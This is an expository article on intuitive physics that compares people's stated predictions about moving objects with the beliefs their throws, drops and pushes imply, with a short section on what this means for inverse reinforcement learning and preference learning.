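# People's stated physical predictions and the physical beliefs their actions imply

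## What it means to read a belief about physics from words or from actions

Intuitive physics is the understanding of the physical world that people have without formal training in physics. It includes judging where a dropped cup will land, whether a stack of plates will stand, and when to close a hand to catch a ball. Cognitive psychologists began studying it in earnest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when experiments found people making large errors about very simple motions. Later experiments found that people predict collisions, poured liquids and unstable towers rather well. According to the entry on intuitive physics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites work up to 2025, researchers have no strong consensus on which framework explains both the successes and the mistakes.

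Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they infer it from a drawing, a spoken answer or a throw. Different kinds of evidence can suggest different beliefs, even for the same person and the same physical event.

### A ball dropped while walking

A person walks in a straight line at 1.5 metres per second, an ordinary pace, holding a ball 1 metre above the floor. They want the ball to hit a mark on the floor ahead, and they must drop it rather than throw it. Where should they let go?

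While the hand holds the ball, the ball moves forward at 1.5 m/s too. Opening the hand removes the support, but nothing pushes the ball backward, so (ignoring air resistance) it keeps its forward speed all the way down. Gravity changes only the vertical part of the motion. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, use the standard pair of equations for a ball that comes loose from a pendulum, and the same pair works here: the ball's horizontal position grows as speed times time, and its height falls by ½gt² when it starts with no vertical speed, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s². Setting the fall equal to the height h and solving for time gives

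t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 1 / 9.81) ≈ 0.45 seconds.

In that time the ball travels 1.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.68 metres forward, so the walker should let go about that far before the mark, a little less than a full step. The ball's weight does not affect this distance. Jogging at 3 m/s doubles it, but raising the hand to 2 m at walking speed increases it only to 0.96 m, because fall time grows with the square root of height.

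If the walker lets go directly above the mark, the ball lands 0.68 m past it. That release would be correct only if the ball lost all its forward speed the instant the hand opened. Krist (2000), in *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, uses the usual name, the straight-down belief, for the mistaken idea that an object released by a moving carrier falls vertically. The mistake is common in action as well as on paper. In a walking version of the task, about half the adults let go right above the target.

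A second mistaken idea that appears often in this literature is the impetus belief, which holds that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it on its old path but fades over time. In the walker's case, it predicts that the ball will move forward briefly until the force runs out, and then drop. Someone who planned their release using this belief would let go before the mark, at a distance that depends on how long they think the force lasts.

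### What the walker says and what the walker does

A situation's *dynamics* are the rules for how it changes over time, including what an action will cause. In the walking drop, the true dynamics are the two equations above, and the straight-down and impetus beliefs are rival accounts of them.

A researcher can study how the walker thinks the ball will move by asking, or by watching where the walker lets go. If asked, the walker might draw the ball's path, describe it, or pick it out from several pictures. A *stated prediction* is whatever a person says, draws or selects in answer to a question about what an object will do. The walker's *action-implied belief* is the account of the dynamics under which letting go at that point would be a good way to hit the mark. A *readout* is any way of measuring what a person believes, such as a drawing, a verbal answer or a throw.

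Identifying an action-implied belief takes more inference than the name suggests, because a single drop can have several explanations. Suppose the walker lets go 0.30 m before the mark. They may hold an impetus belief and expect the ball to carry on for 0.30 m and then drop. They may have the right kind of account but think the ball falls in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.45, which would take gravity about five times as strong as the Earth's. They may have misjudged their own walking speed as 0.66 m/s. Or they could have known exactly where to let go but opened their hand a quarter of a second late, in which case the release reflects no false belief.

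More drops can partly separate these explanations. The same person could walk at the same speed with the ball held at 2 m. If they assume the ball always carries 0.30 m forward, they should again release it 0.30 m before the mark. If their hand opens a quarter of a second late, they should now release it 0.58 m before the mark. Overestimating gravity and underestimating walking speed both give 0.42 m, so separating those two would take another variation, such as telling the walker how fast they are going. The better action experiments therefore vary the set-up and repeat it many times.

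An action may fit the true dynamics even if the person holds no belief about them in the literal sense. Someone who has practised the drop for an afternoon may let go at the right spot from habit, without relying on any account of how objects fall. Researchers disagree in a similar way about catching. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023), a review of the field, cites evidence that an accurate internal representation of gravity guides people's hands when they intercept falling objects, but it also cites researchers who doubt that catchers need one. An action-implied belief is therefore best taken as a description of what the action fits. We need further evidence to conclude that anything in the person's head corresponds to it.

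### Four ways for the two readouts to combine

With a right and a wrong answer on each side, the walking drop allows four outcomes.

| | Lets go about 0.68 m before the mark | Lets go directly above the mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Says the ball will travel forward as it falls** | Right statement, right action | Right statement, wrong action |
| **Says the ball will fall straight down** | Wrong statement, right action | Wrong statement, wrong action |

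Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when two measures of what appears to be the same knowledge disagree systematically. In the best-known kind, a person acts correctly despite giving a wrong answer, like an athlete who cannot explain the shot. In the other kind, the person gives the right answer but acts wrongly. The disagreement must be systematic in both cases because a single action can miss through poor timing. If a person moving at 1.5 m/s releases an object a tenth of a second late, it lands 15 cm farther along, so one bad drop by someone who gave the right answer is weak evidence of a dissociation.

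The table also misses some differences in behaviour. A person's statement and action can both be wrong and still disagree, as when someone says the ball will fall straight down but lets go 0.30 m early. A statement can also be correct but imprecise. Someone who says "it will land ahead of me" and privately expects 20 cm has the direction right but will still miss the mark by nearly half a metre.

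### Why a goal cannot be read off an action alone

The disagreement matters beyond psychology and physics teaching because people constantly use behaviour to work out what others want, as do economists and engineers. This is difficult because people choose an action for the effect they expect, which may differ from the effect it has. Suppose someone who wants to leave a room pushes hard on a door that opens inward. An observer who considered only the result would conclude that the person wanted to stay inside. To infer the actual goal, the observer has to assume that the person thinks the door opens outward. Similarly, if the walker releases an object directly above a mark, they are aiming for the mark if they expect the object to fall straight down, but for a spot 0.68 m farther on if they expect it to keep moving forward as it falls.

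Economists have long known this problem from studying choices under uncertainty. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) observed that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect, but Manski recommended asking people to report their expectations as probabilities. This is sensible for incomes or stock prices, but for a dropped ball it works only if the prediction people state is the belief they acted on, and a dissociation between predictions and actions is a reason to doubt that it is.

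In machine learning, the problem is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function* that scores how well the computer does (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and the computer learns by trial and error to score highly. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from a person's observed actions, given assumptions about how the person chooses. Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Rawat and Rust write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. An inverse reinforcement learning program is one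 kind of *preference learner*, which is any system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour, choices or statements.

That definition depends heavily on its assumptions. A driver who takes the slow road may like the view or may think the road is fast, and the trip record is the same either way. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people are right about what their actions will do. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. When the goal is obvious, researchers can instead assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server wants to win the game. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the study recovers what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. An observer generally cannot recover both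 wants and beliefs from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann to this effect, which is that a method must either assume how the person turns wants into actions or learn it from another source of data.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) dropped the assumption that people know the true dynamics. They treat a person's actions as close to optimal under an *internal dynamics model*, the possibly wrong representation of the dynamics that the person is assumed to plan with. They point out that a standard method that equates this model with reality will learn the wrong rewards from a person who is mistaken about the physics. The argument is sound, but one of their examples of a faulty internal model is a classic finding about people's *judgments* of projectile motion, which they describe as closer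 to impetus theory than to Newton. Using that finding to infer the model behind people's actions assumes that people act on the physics they profess, which is an empirical question.

### What a fair comparison requires

Poor measurement can easily create a mismatch between what people say and what they do. A study has to rule out ordinary explanations like this one before it can treat a mismatch as evidence of two different beliefs.

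Both readouts must use the same physical problem, but in much of the older literature they don't. Smith and colleagues note that experiments reporting errors tended to ask for drawings or explanations, while those reporting accuracy tended to ask for a single judgment of a quantity such as a weight or a future position. The two groups of experiments often concerned different events as well, so the contrast in results could be due to the physics or to the response format. Smith and colleagues gave the same students one problem in three forms. A ball swings on a cord, the cord is cut, and the students had to draw the ball's path, move a bucket to catch it, and time the cut so that the ball fell into a fixed bucket.

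The statement and the action must also be compared on the same quantity. Suppose the walker draws the ball's path as a straight diagonal line that meets the floor 0.68 m ahead. The shape is wrong, since the true path is a curve, but the landing point is right, and the release depends only on that. If a researcher marked the drawing wrong and the drop right, the apparent dissociation would come from scoring them on different quantities. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, make relevance one of their four criteria for comparing what people report with what they do, and illustrate it with an experiment on shoppers. Asked to choose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings, people tended to take the one on the right and then explained the choice by its quality. Newell and Shanks suggest that the shoppers may have compared the items one by one from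 left to right, keeping the latest if it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, quality was an honest answer, and asking about position was the wrong way to test whether they knew their own reasons.

People also need the same information when they state a prediction as when they act. A walker feels their own speed, but a line drawing of a walker doesn't show speed, so a question about distance has no correct answer. In the pendulum study, students watched the ball swing in the catching and releasing tasks but drew on a sheet of still pictures. Because of this difference, Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which one group saw the pendulum move before drawing and another saw only its final position. Newell and Shanks propose a related criterion, sensitivity, under which the question should come with the same cues that were present when the person acted. They also propose immediacy,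 under which the question should come soon after the action so that forgetting isn't mistaken for ignorance.

It is harder to make the two measures equally precise. The pendulum students each made 240 catches and 240 releases but only four drawings. Averaging over hundreds of attempts cancels much of the random variation in a person's responses, while averaging over four drawings leaves most of it in. This noise can make it look as if actions and drawings reflect different beliefs when they reflect the same one. By a standard result in measurement theory, if half the variation in each of two measures is random error, the correlation between them will be only about 0.5 even when a single belief drives both. Smith and colleagues therefore leave open, for one of their measures, whether drawing relies on more idiosyncratic processes or is just "a much noisier read-out from the same process".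 One remedy is to check how well a person's catches predict their other catches, and use that as a benchmark for how well the catches could predict the drawings.

It also helps to measure statements and actions in the same people. If half of one group say that the ball falls straight down and half of another group let go of it above the mark, the equal proportions don't show that any one person would do both.

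Finally, participants should not be able to learn the answer during the procedure. A walker who sees the first ball land well past the mark can let go earlier next time, and after a few tries will be accurate whatever they believe about falling objects. Their drops would then reflect this practice rather than the beliefs they came in with and expressed in their drawing. Krist had children drop the ball repeatedly without feedback, partly for this reason. In the pendulum experiment, Smith and colleagues hid the ball's path after the cut and told students only whether it had landed in the bucket. They found no evidence that students improved over the trials.

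## What people draw and say about moving objects

Most of the evidence on stated predictions comes from experiments in which students looked at a diagram and drew, chose or described what would happen next. On many of these problems, a third to a half of educated adults predicted a simple motion incorrectly.

### Curved tubes, pendulums and aeroplanes

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked people to predict the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. Inside the tube, the wall pushes the ball sideways and bends its path. Once the ball is out, nothing pushes it sideways, so it rolls straight in the direction it was heading at the exit. But for a spiral tube, 51% predicted that the ball would keep curving, according to Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*. People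 who had never taken a physics course made the most errors.

If a pendulum's cord breaks, the ball falls in a parabola when it is at the bottom of the swing, where it is moving sideways, and straight down when it is at the top, where it has stopped for an instant. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green gave people problems like this in 1981. Some predicted that the ball would continue along its old arc for a while and then drop straight down. About a third expected a parabola even when the cord broke at the top, as Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues (2021) note in *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion*.

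The straight-down belief also appears in paper-and-pencil tasks. Cooke and Breedin cite a 1983 finding by McCloskey that 36% of people predicted a ball dropped from a moving aeroplane would fall straight down. Vicovaro reviews another task in which about half the participants made the same mistake about a ball released by a horizontally moving carrier.

McCloskey thought that many of these errors came from the impetus belief. He asked 13 people to think aloud while they solved motion problems, interviewed them at length afterwards, and concluded that 11 held an impetus theory. His 1983 Scientific American article, *Intuitive Physics*, likened people's answers to a theory from the three centuries before Newton. The comparison works well for the tube and the pendulum, where the ball would pick up a curved impetus and follow it until it fades. It works less well for the aeroplane, because a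 ball with a forward impetus should travel forward for at least a moment. To explain why people predict a vertical drop, we have to add that an object gains no impetus from being carried.

### Thrown balls that speed up

An error about thrown balls is harder still to fit to the impetus belief. If we ignore the air, a ball's speed after release depends only on how high it has risen:

v² = v₀² − 2gy,

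where v₀ is its speed on leaving the hand and y is its height above the hand. A ball thrown at 20 m/s has slowed to about 17.4 m/s by the time it is 5 m up, and it returns to 20 m/s only when it comes back down to the height of the hand. Air resistance slows it further, so a real ball is fastest at the moment of release.

Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, gave 176 students at the University of Virginia a drawing of one stick figure throwing a ball to another along either a curved or a straight path. The students marked where the ball would be fastest and then chose a description of how its speed would change. On average, they put the mark near the middle of the flight, and 47% chose a description in which the ball speeds up after leaving the hand. Of the 84 who saw the curved path, only 27 correctly chose the description in which the ball slows down and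 then speeds up.

Some of them may have been thinking only of the ball's horizontal speed, but that stays constant without air and decreases with air resistance, so they would still be wrong. The drawing did not cause the mistake either. When 84 psychology students in England answered the multiple-choice question before seeing any picture, 61% said the ball would speed up. In another group of 48, most of them studying sport, 40% said so, and the regular ball players did no better than the rest. Hecht and Bertamini acknowledge that this last group may have been too small to reveal a subtle advantage.

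Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people extend the thrower's action to the ball. The hand speeds up until it lets go, and people may expect the ball to keep speeding up in flight. Someone who believed in impetus would instead expect the ball to slow down, because an impetus should start to fade as soon as the ball leaves the hand.

People are also vague about the shape of the flight. Hecht and Bertamini asked 96 students to rate how natural 12 drawn paths looked. One path, from a 1577 guide for Saxon gunners, showed a cannonball climbing in a straight line, turning through an arc and dropping vertically. The students disliked paths made only of straight lines, but they rated the gunners' path about as natural as a hyperbola and rated a sine curve slightly above the parabola. Someone who accepts so many shapes may not have a particular path in mind when asked to draw one.

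### Heavier objects fall faster

In studies, laypeople asked how long objects of different weights take to fall consistently say the heavier one lands first, and so do some university physics students. This is false in a vacuum, where weight makes no difference, just as it made none for the walker's ball.

The belief that heavy things fall faster is partly right in air, and people who hold it may simply have noticed this. Drag depends on an object's size, shape and speed, so two spheres of the same size meet the same drag at the same speed, but the lighter one has less weight to overcome it. Vicovaro and colleagues recount an experiment by Giovanni Battista Riccioli, who dropped two clay spheres of equal size from about 85 m up a tower in Bologna. One weighed twice as much as the other and landed about a second earlier.

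To tell whether this is a mistake, we need to know how much faster people think heavy things fall. Vicovaro and colleagues compare two 5 cm spheres, one of wood (55 g) and one of polystyrene (5 g). By their drag equation, the wooden sphere takes 0.64 seconds to fall 2 m and the polystyrene one takes 0.66 seconds, so the polystyrene is still about 12 cm above the floor when the wood lands.

Vicovaro and colleagues then showed people life-size virtual spheres that looked like wood or polystyrene, falling from about 2 m. In the first experiment, participants adjusted the motion until it looked natural. In the second, they compared falls in a vacuum with falls through air, and in the third, they estimated where the sphere would be after a given time. Participants expected the wooden-looking sphere to fall much faster than the polystyrene-looking one, but their responses did not account for air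 drag. If they had learned from experience with air that heavy objects fall faster, we would expect them to find the falls with drag more natural. The researchers conclude that people use a rough rule linking weight to speed.

The spheres were images, so participants had to guess their weight from how the surfaces looked. The result is still good evidence that the belief is not just an artefact of word problems.

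### A theory, a set of pieces or a rule of thumb

McCloskey described people's ideas about motion as coherent, general and well developed. If he is right, a person should give the same kind of answer whenever the relevant physics is the same, even if the pictures look different. Others, including the education researcher Andrea diSessa, have argued that people hold a collection of fairly separate explanations, each tied to particular situations. Someone might believe that motion dies away and that heavy things are hard to move, but never have combined the two beliefs into a theory.

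Cooke and Breedin tested this with 60 people: 40 students at Rice University and 20 employees of NASA or its contractor Lockheed. Each person solved 12 problems, three versions each of a curved tube, a ball rolling off a cliff, a pendulum whose string is cut, and a rocket. Half the participants drew the object's path and half chose it from four pictures. The rocket drifts sideways through space and then fires its engine at right angles to the drift. Its sideways speed stays constant while the engine steadily adds speed in the new direction. Gravity does the same to the ball, so both follow a parabola.

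Among the 30 people who had not taken a college physics course with a lab, the number of correct answers (out of 45 in each cell) was:

| Problem | Drew the path | Chose the path |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | 39 | 39 |
| Cliff | 18 | 31 |
| Pendulum | 11 | 30 |
| Rocket | 5 | 10 |

The same equations govern the cliff and rocket problems, but people did far better on the cliff. People were also right more often when they chose a path than when they drew one, 61% against 41% overall. Some of that gap is probably luck, since a person with no idea has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly. Such guessing would raise the overall score from 41% to about 55%. On the pendulum problem, it would raise the score only from 24% to about 43%, but 67% of the people who chose a path were right, so some of them apparently recognised a path they would not have drawn.

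Participants also had to explain each answer, and only 83 of the 720 explanations relied on impetus, even under Cooke and Breedin's broad definition. Judges marked the explanation wrong for more than half of the correct paths. Cooke and Breedin concluded that people construct both the path and the explanation on the spot, from cues in the problem and whatever they happen to know.

This result is weaker evidence against a single general theory than the figure of 83 suggests. Nearly half of the explanations left out a crucial factor, were vague or simply restated the problem, so they are little help in working out what the person believed. That leaves 166 wrong explanations, exactly half of which appealed to impetus. Cooke and Breedin concede that longer interviews like McCloskey's might have turned up more definite beliefs. But two hours of close questioning may also lead people to invent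 a theory they had never used before.

The comparison between the cliff and the rocket has a similar weakness. The two problems are the same in Newtonian mechanics, but someone who believes in impetus might reasonably treat a firing engine differently from gravity, and different answers would then not be a sign of incoherence. The difference between drawing and choosing is harder for a defender of the theory to explain, because both tasks pose the same physical problem.

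A compromise is to treat impetus as a rule of thumb that people use when nothing more specific comes to mind. A box pushed across a floor does stop soon after the push ends, and Vicovaro notes that impetus is a reasonable guide in a world full of friction. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander found in 1986 that people make fewer errors when the curved tube becomes a garden hose with water running through it. This account would explain the difference, since people have seen water leave a hose and don't need a general rule. But the account can fit almost any result. Unless its supporters specify beforehand when people will use the rule, they can always attribute a contrary answer to some other rule.

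Children's drawings suggest that people acquire the tube error. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and the school-age children did worse, so the error is unlikely to come merely from lack of experience. McCloskey and Kohl had conjectured in 1983 that people overgeneralise from wheels, which keep turning for a while after a push. The children's results are consistent with that conjecture, but also with the idea that children are building a theory of motion.

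On balance, the evidence favours the view that people use separate rules and fragments of knowledge over the view that they hold one coherent theory. The same few wrong answers recur across people and problems, so the errors aren't random. But a person's answer to one problem poorly predicts their answer to another.

### Whether moving pictures remove the errors

People's errors might come from being shown still diagrams of tubes or pendulums, which are odd things to reason about. Vicovaro describes a now-popular account on which people predict events by running a mental simulation, much like the physics engine in a video game. The simulation uses roughly correct laws but noisy information about objects' positions and speeds. On this account, people should do well with realistic moving scenes and may do badly with abstract drawings.

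There is good evidence that seeing motion sometimes helps people recognize the correct path. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed people correct and incorrect paths out of the curved tube, either in still pictures or in motion. Adults picked the correct path more often when they saw the motion. Both groups judged complete paths, so the benefit came from the motion and not from having options to choose between.

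Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, point out that anyone will say a stationary object falls straight down when dropped. People who draw a parabola for a pendulum ball cut loose at the top of its swing have correct beliefs about falling but fail to notice that the ball is stationary. An animation separates the swinging from the falling, so viewers can see that the parabola is impossible.

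Cooke and Breedin, however, found that animation made no difference to how accurately people predicted paths. The tube problem left little room for improvement, since 165 of the 180 answers were correct, but the other three problems left plenty. Half of the people in the animated condition saw the motion only up to the moment of release and had to draw the rest, so only 15 people saw complete moving paths. Although that group is small, the result still suggests that adding motion does not reliably improve people's predictions.

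Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation helps people judge an object's motion only when a single property of the object matters to how it moves. An observer watching a falling ball need only follow the position of its centre. The motion of a spinning object also depends on how its mass is spread out, and people judge it badly even when they watch it move.

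One of their animations showed a satellite spinning in space while its solar panels opened. Opening the panels moves mass outward and slows the spin, just as a spinning skater slows down by extending their arms. Observers rejected the animation if the satellite stopped or reversed, but they judged every other outcome equally natural, including speeding up.

People also mispredict how wheels roll. A solid disk beats a hoop down a ramp, whatever their masses and radii. If both roll without slipping, the disk accelerates at two-thirds, and the hoop at half, the rate of an object sliding without friction, because more of the hoop's mass is at the rim and has to be set turning. Proffitt and Kaiser report that people generally thought the distribution of mass was irrelevant. So did 20 high-school physics teachers when they had to answer from immediate intuition, although they could solve the problem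 given time and something to write with. A researcher could therefore record either of two predictions from the same teacher, depending on how long the teacher has to think.

The errors sometimes persist even with a single moving ball. Hecht and Bertamini animated their stick figures and asked 11 students in Munich to rate how natural each throw looked. For shallow throws (10°), the students rated a ball that sped up after release as more natural than one with constant horizontal speed. For steep throws (45°), they preferred the constant speed. But Hecht and Bertamini had to vary gravity between trials to keep the display the same size, and in the shallow throws it never exceeded 5.6 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth. None of the shallow throws was fully correct, so the students' preference for the ball that sped up is weaker evidence of error than it seems.

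A follow-up used normal gravity, a three-dimensional scene and a launch angle of 22.5°. This time, the nine students rated the correct throw highest on average. A ball that sped up just after release still came second, ahead of all the other faulty throws, and two of the nine preferred it. The error was smaller than before, but with nine people and several changes at once, it is hard to say why.

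The straight-down belief is more persistent. Vicovaro describes a study in which people watched videos and animations of an object released by a moving carrier. About half reported that the object fell vertically, although it followed a parabola. They probably judged its position against the carrier. If the carrier keeps moving at the same speed and air resistance is small, the object stays directly beneath it, so it does fall straight down relative to the carrier. The researchers who ran the study speculated that the straight-down belief comes from seeing objects fall this way. If they are right, watching more falling objects could strengthen the mistake.

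Imagining an action can also change people's answers. In one study that Vicovaro reviews, participants made wrong predictions about friction when they reasoned in the abstract, but correct ones when they imagined pushing an object across a surface. In another, people predicted the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass more accurately when they imagined tilting the glass themselves. Participants in both studies only stated predictions, but they may have drawn on knowledge they normally use to move things.

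It is risky to infer from a drawing what someone would do with a real object. If people say that a dropped ball falls straight down, they should release it directly above the mark, and many adults do this when trying to hit a mark while walking. A drawing of the ball moving forward and then dropping implies only that the person would let go somewhere before the mark, and they may never have said how far before.

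## Throwing, dropping and pushing objects at a target

We can learn more about what people expect an object to do from throws, drops and pushes than from catches. A person throwing a ball has to set its speed and direction for the whole flight before letting go, whereas a person catching one can keep adjusting their hand until it arrives. However, a practised thrower may get the release right out of habit.

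### Piaget's sling

Piaget (1976), in *The Grasp of Consciousness*, studied the stage at which children can do something but don't yet know how they do it. In one task, children whirled an object in a sling and let go so that it flew to a target. They could hit the target, but when asked where they had let go, they gave the wrong place.

The right place to let go isn't obvious, because a whirled object flies off in whatever direction it was moving at the moment of release. If a child stands 2 m from the target and swings the object in a level circle with a radius of half a metre, they need to let go about 76°, or roughly a fifth of a turn, before the point nearest the target. If they let go at the nearest point, the object flies off at right angles to the direction they want. At one turn per second, letting go even a hundredth of a second late makes the object miss by about 12 cm.

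A child who manages this has learned a precise movement, but their wrong report is harder to interpret. Piaget asked about the child's own hand, and people misreport their movements even when making them requires no knowledge of physics. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* (Jennings and Davies, 2017) recounts an earlier finding of Piaget's that children and adults make mistakes in describing how they crawl, even just after crawling. The children with the sling may not have noticed when their fingers opened. To find out whether they had a false belief about the flight, a researcher would have to ask them where the object would go if someone let go at a given point.

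### Pushing a ball off a ledge

Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening (1993) came closer to comparing an action with a prediction about the same quantity. In their experiment, which Vicovaro reviews, children pushed a tennis ball by hand along a raised horizontal surface so that it went over the edge and landed on a target on the ground. Like the walker's ball, the tennis ball falls from height H in √(2H/g) seconds, and in that time it has to cover the horizontal distance D from the edge to the target. Its speed at the edge must therefore be

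V = D / √(2H/g) = √(g/2) × D/√H.

Since √(g/2) is the same for every push, the required speed is proportional to D/√H. A target twice as far away needs twice the speed. A ledge four times as high needs half the speed, because the ball is in the air for twice as long. Some worked values, in metres per second:

| Height of ledge | Target 0.5 m from edge | Target 1 m from edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 2.2 | 4.4 |
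| 0.5 m | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 m | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The children's pushes followed this rule. But when they had to predict the speed without seeing the ball move, they ignored the height. If they had pushed the way they judged, they would have missed badly. A ball pushed from the 1 m ledge just fast enough to hit a target 1 m away would land only 0.5 m away if pushed at the same speed from the 0.25 m ledge.

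*Perception and understanding of effects of gravity and inertia on object motion* (Kim and Spelke, 1999) cites this experiment, along with Piaget's work, as evidence that the knowledge children show in their actions can differ from the knowledge they show in their judgments from as early as age 5. Kim and Spelke asked children aged 2 to 6 to predict where a ball would end up after rolling off a surface, without letting them see it fall. Children took gravity into account by age 2 but began to allow for the ball's continued forward motion only at 5 or 6. A 5-year-old may therefore be able to push a ball onto a distant target while only starting to predict that a ball leaving a ledge will keep going forward.

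The fit to the square root is some evidence that the children's pushes reflected an accurate understanding of falling, even though their stated predictions did not, because cruder rules would give different pushes. For example, a child who knew the right speed for the lowest and highest ledges in the table, and estimated the middle one by drawing a straight line between them, would push at 3.7 m/s instead of 3.1 and overshoot a target 1 m away by about 18 cm. But a child who can see where each ball lands can also adjust the push separately for each ledge. Their pushes would then end up following the rule even if they had no idea how height and distance combine.

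The two measures also differ in how familiar they are to children, who push things every day but seldom have to put a value on a speed. This could make their judgments noisier, but noise should blur the effect of distance as well as that of height, so it doesn't easily explain why the effect of height in particular was missing.

### When the action itself is artificial

Adults can show a similar gap between two ways of acting. Vicovaro describes a virtual-reality study in which participants propelled real pucks of different masses towards targets at different distances. If friction slows a sliding puck at a steady rate, the puck needs twice the starting speed to travel four times as far, and a puck twice as heavy needs twice the push to reach the same speed. Participants' behaviour fitted a Newtonian model. In a more abstract version, where they saw the task on a monitor and responded by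 pressing keys, a simplified rule of thumb described their behaviour better.

People in the second version were still trying to get a puck to a target, without having to describe or draw anything, and a preference learner watching them would record a series of actions. If the difference came from the controls, then people's actions can imply one belief when they push with an arm and another when they press a key. Vicovaro notes that researchers in this debate disagree about whether "action" means only handling physical objects or also includes working with virtual ones.

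Capucilli (2007), in *Throwing Kinematics and Children's Abilities in the Imaginary Ball Situation*, describes a preliminary study by Rieser and colleagues in which children aged 3 to 5 threw at targets at several distances. The children adjusted their throwing movement to the distance when they threw a real ball, but not when they pretended to throw. Adults adjusted theirs even when pretending. Perhaps the children could use what they knew about throwing only with a ball in hand. Or they may have thought that any recognisable pretend throw would do, since an imaginary ball can't miss.

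### Dropping a ball on the move

Unlike in the tasks above, people who drop a ball while walking make errors about as often in their actions as in their statements. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) asked people to walk along a straight path with a ball and drop it so that it would hit a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target, roughly the same share as had wrongly predicted, in the researchers' earlier paper-and-pencil task, that a dropped object would fall straight down.

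The matching shares don't show that the same people made both mistakes. Walkers may also let go above the target because they can easily see when their hand is over it, while nothing on the floor marks the correct release point. Even someone who had never thought about how the ball would fall might let go there.

Krist asked children aged 6, 8 and 12 to try repeatedly to hit a target by dropping a ball while moving, and also to judge the best place to let go. Most of the 6- and 8-year-olds chose the point right above the target, while most of the 12-year-olds correctly chose a point before it. The children who chose the point right above the target also dropped the ball significantly later than those who judged correctly.

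This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that people act on a mistaken belief they also express. Krist's children also got no feedback. The target was sometimes on the floor and sometimes on a table. A ball has less time to travel forward before it hits the table, so the child should let go later. Someone who believes that the ball falls straight down has no reason to change the release point.

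Age complicates the comparison because most of the children who judged correctly were 12, and most of those with the straight-down belief were younger. Krist found that children's ability to carry out an action as planned also varies with age, so a 6-year-old might drop the ball late because they believe it falls straight down, because their hand opens late, or both. Krist reports that three further experiments support the view that children use their naive beliefs to plan their actions. Vicovaro also counts a study of moving drops by 6- to 12-year-olds and adults among those that found no dissociation between action and judgment.

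Most 12-year-olds judged correctly, while about half of the adult walkers let go in the wrong place. This doesn't show that people get worse at this as they grow up, because the two groups did different things. Krist's question about the best release point may have prompted the children to think about the ball's forward motion. Adults who were just told to walk and drop a ball may not have thought about it at all.

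Researchers have proposed several explanations for people's errors about carried objects in particular. According to Hecht and Bertamini, some, including Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening, concluded that people know a released object accelerates downward but think this new motion replaces the object's existing motion, when in fact the two add together. Shaffer, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *An anti-inertial motion bias explains people discounting inertial motion of carried objects*, propose a general bias against inertial motion to explain both the belief that carried objects fall straight down and people's beliefs about the pendulum problem. Another possible explanation is that a moving carrier creates an illusion of vertical fall, but Krist's results suggest that the straight-down belief doesn't come directly from a perceptual illusion.

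### Curved pushes and a slingshot

People also make the curved-tube error when they act. McCloskey and Kohl (1983) asked people to push a puck through a slightly curved, C-shaped path. A straight push would get the puck through if the path was wide enough for its bend. For example, if a path bends through a quarter circle with its inner edge 50 cm from the centre and its outer edge 75 cm away, a small puck can cross it in a straight line that just grazes the inner edge. A puck travels in a straight line once released, but people who expect it to keep curving might swing it in an arc before letting go, hoping it will follow the bend. It would then run out of the path.

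According to Jennings and Davies, 25% of the participants showed some sign of the impetus belief. On a questionnaire afterwards, those who had failed to get the puck through with a straight push indicated that a curved method might have worked. Their statements and actions therefore seem to agree, although people who have just failed may also look for a reason to think their method was sensible. Vicovaro also treats the experiment as a case in which one mistaken rule can explain both what people predict and how they handle moving objects.

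The 25% is lower than the rate of curved answers on paper, which Jennings and Davies put at about 36% on average in earlier studies, and at 49% among people with no formal physics education. But the puck task can miss an impetus belief, because someone who thinks that a swung puck will curve may still notice that a straight push is easier. A curved push is therefore fairly good evidence of the belief, but a straight push is only weak evidence that the person lacks it. A person given a drawing of a tube has to commit to a path, whether curved or straight.

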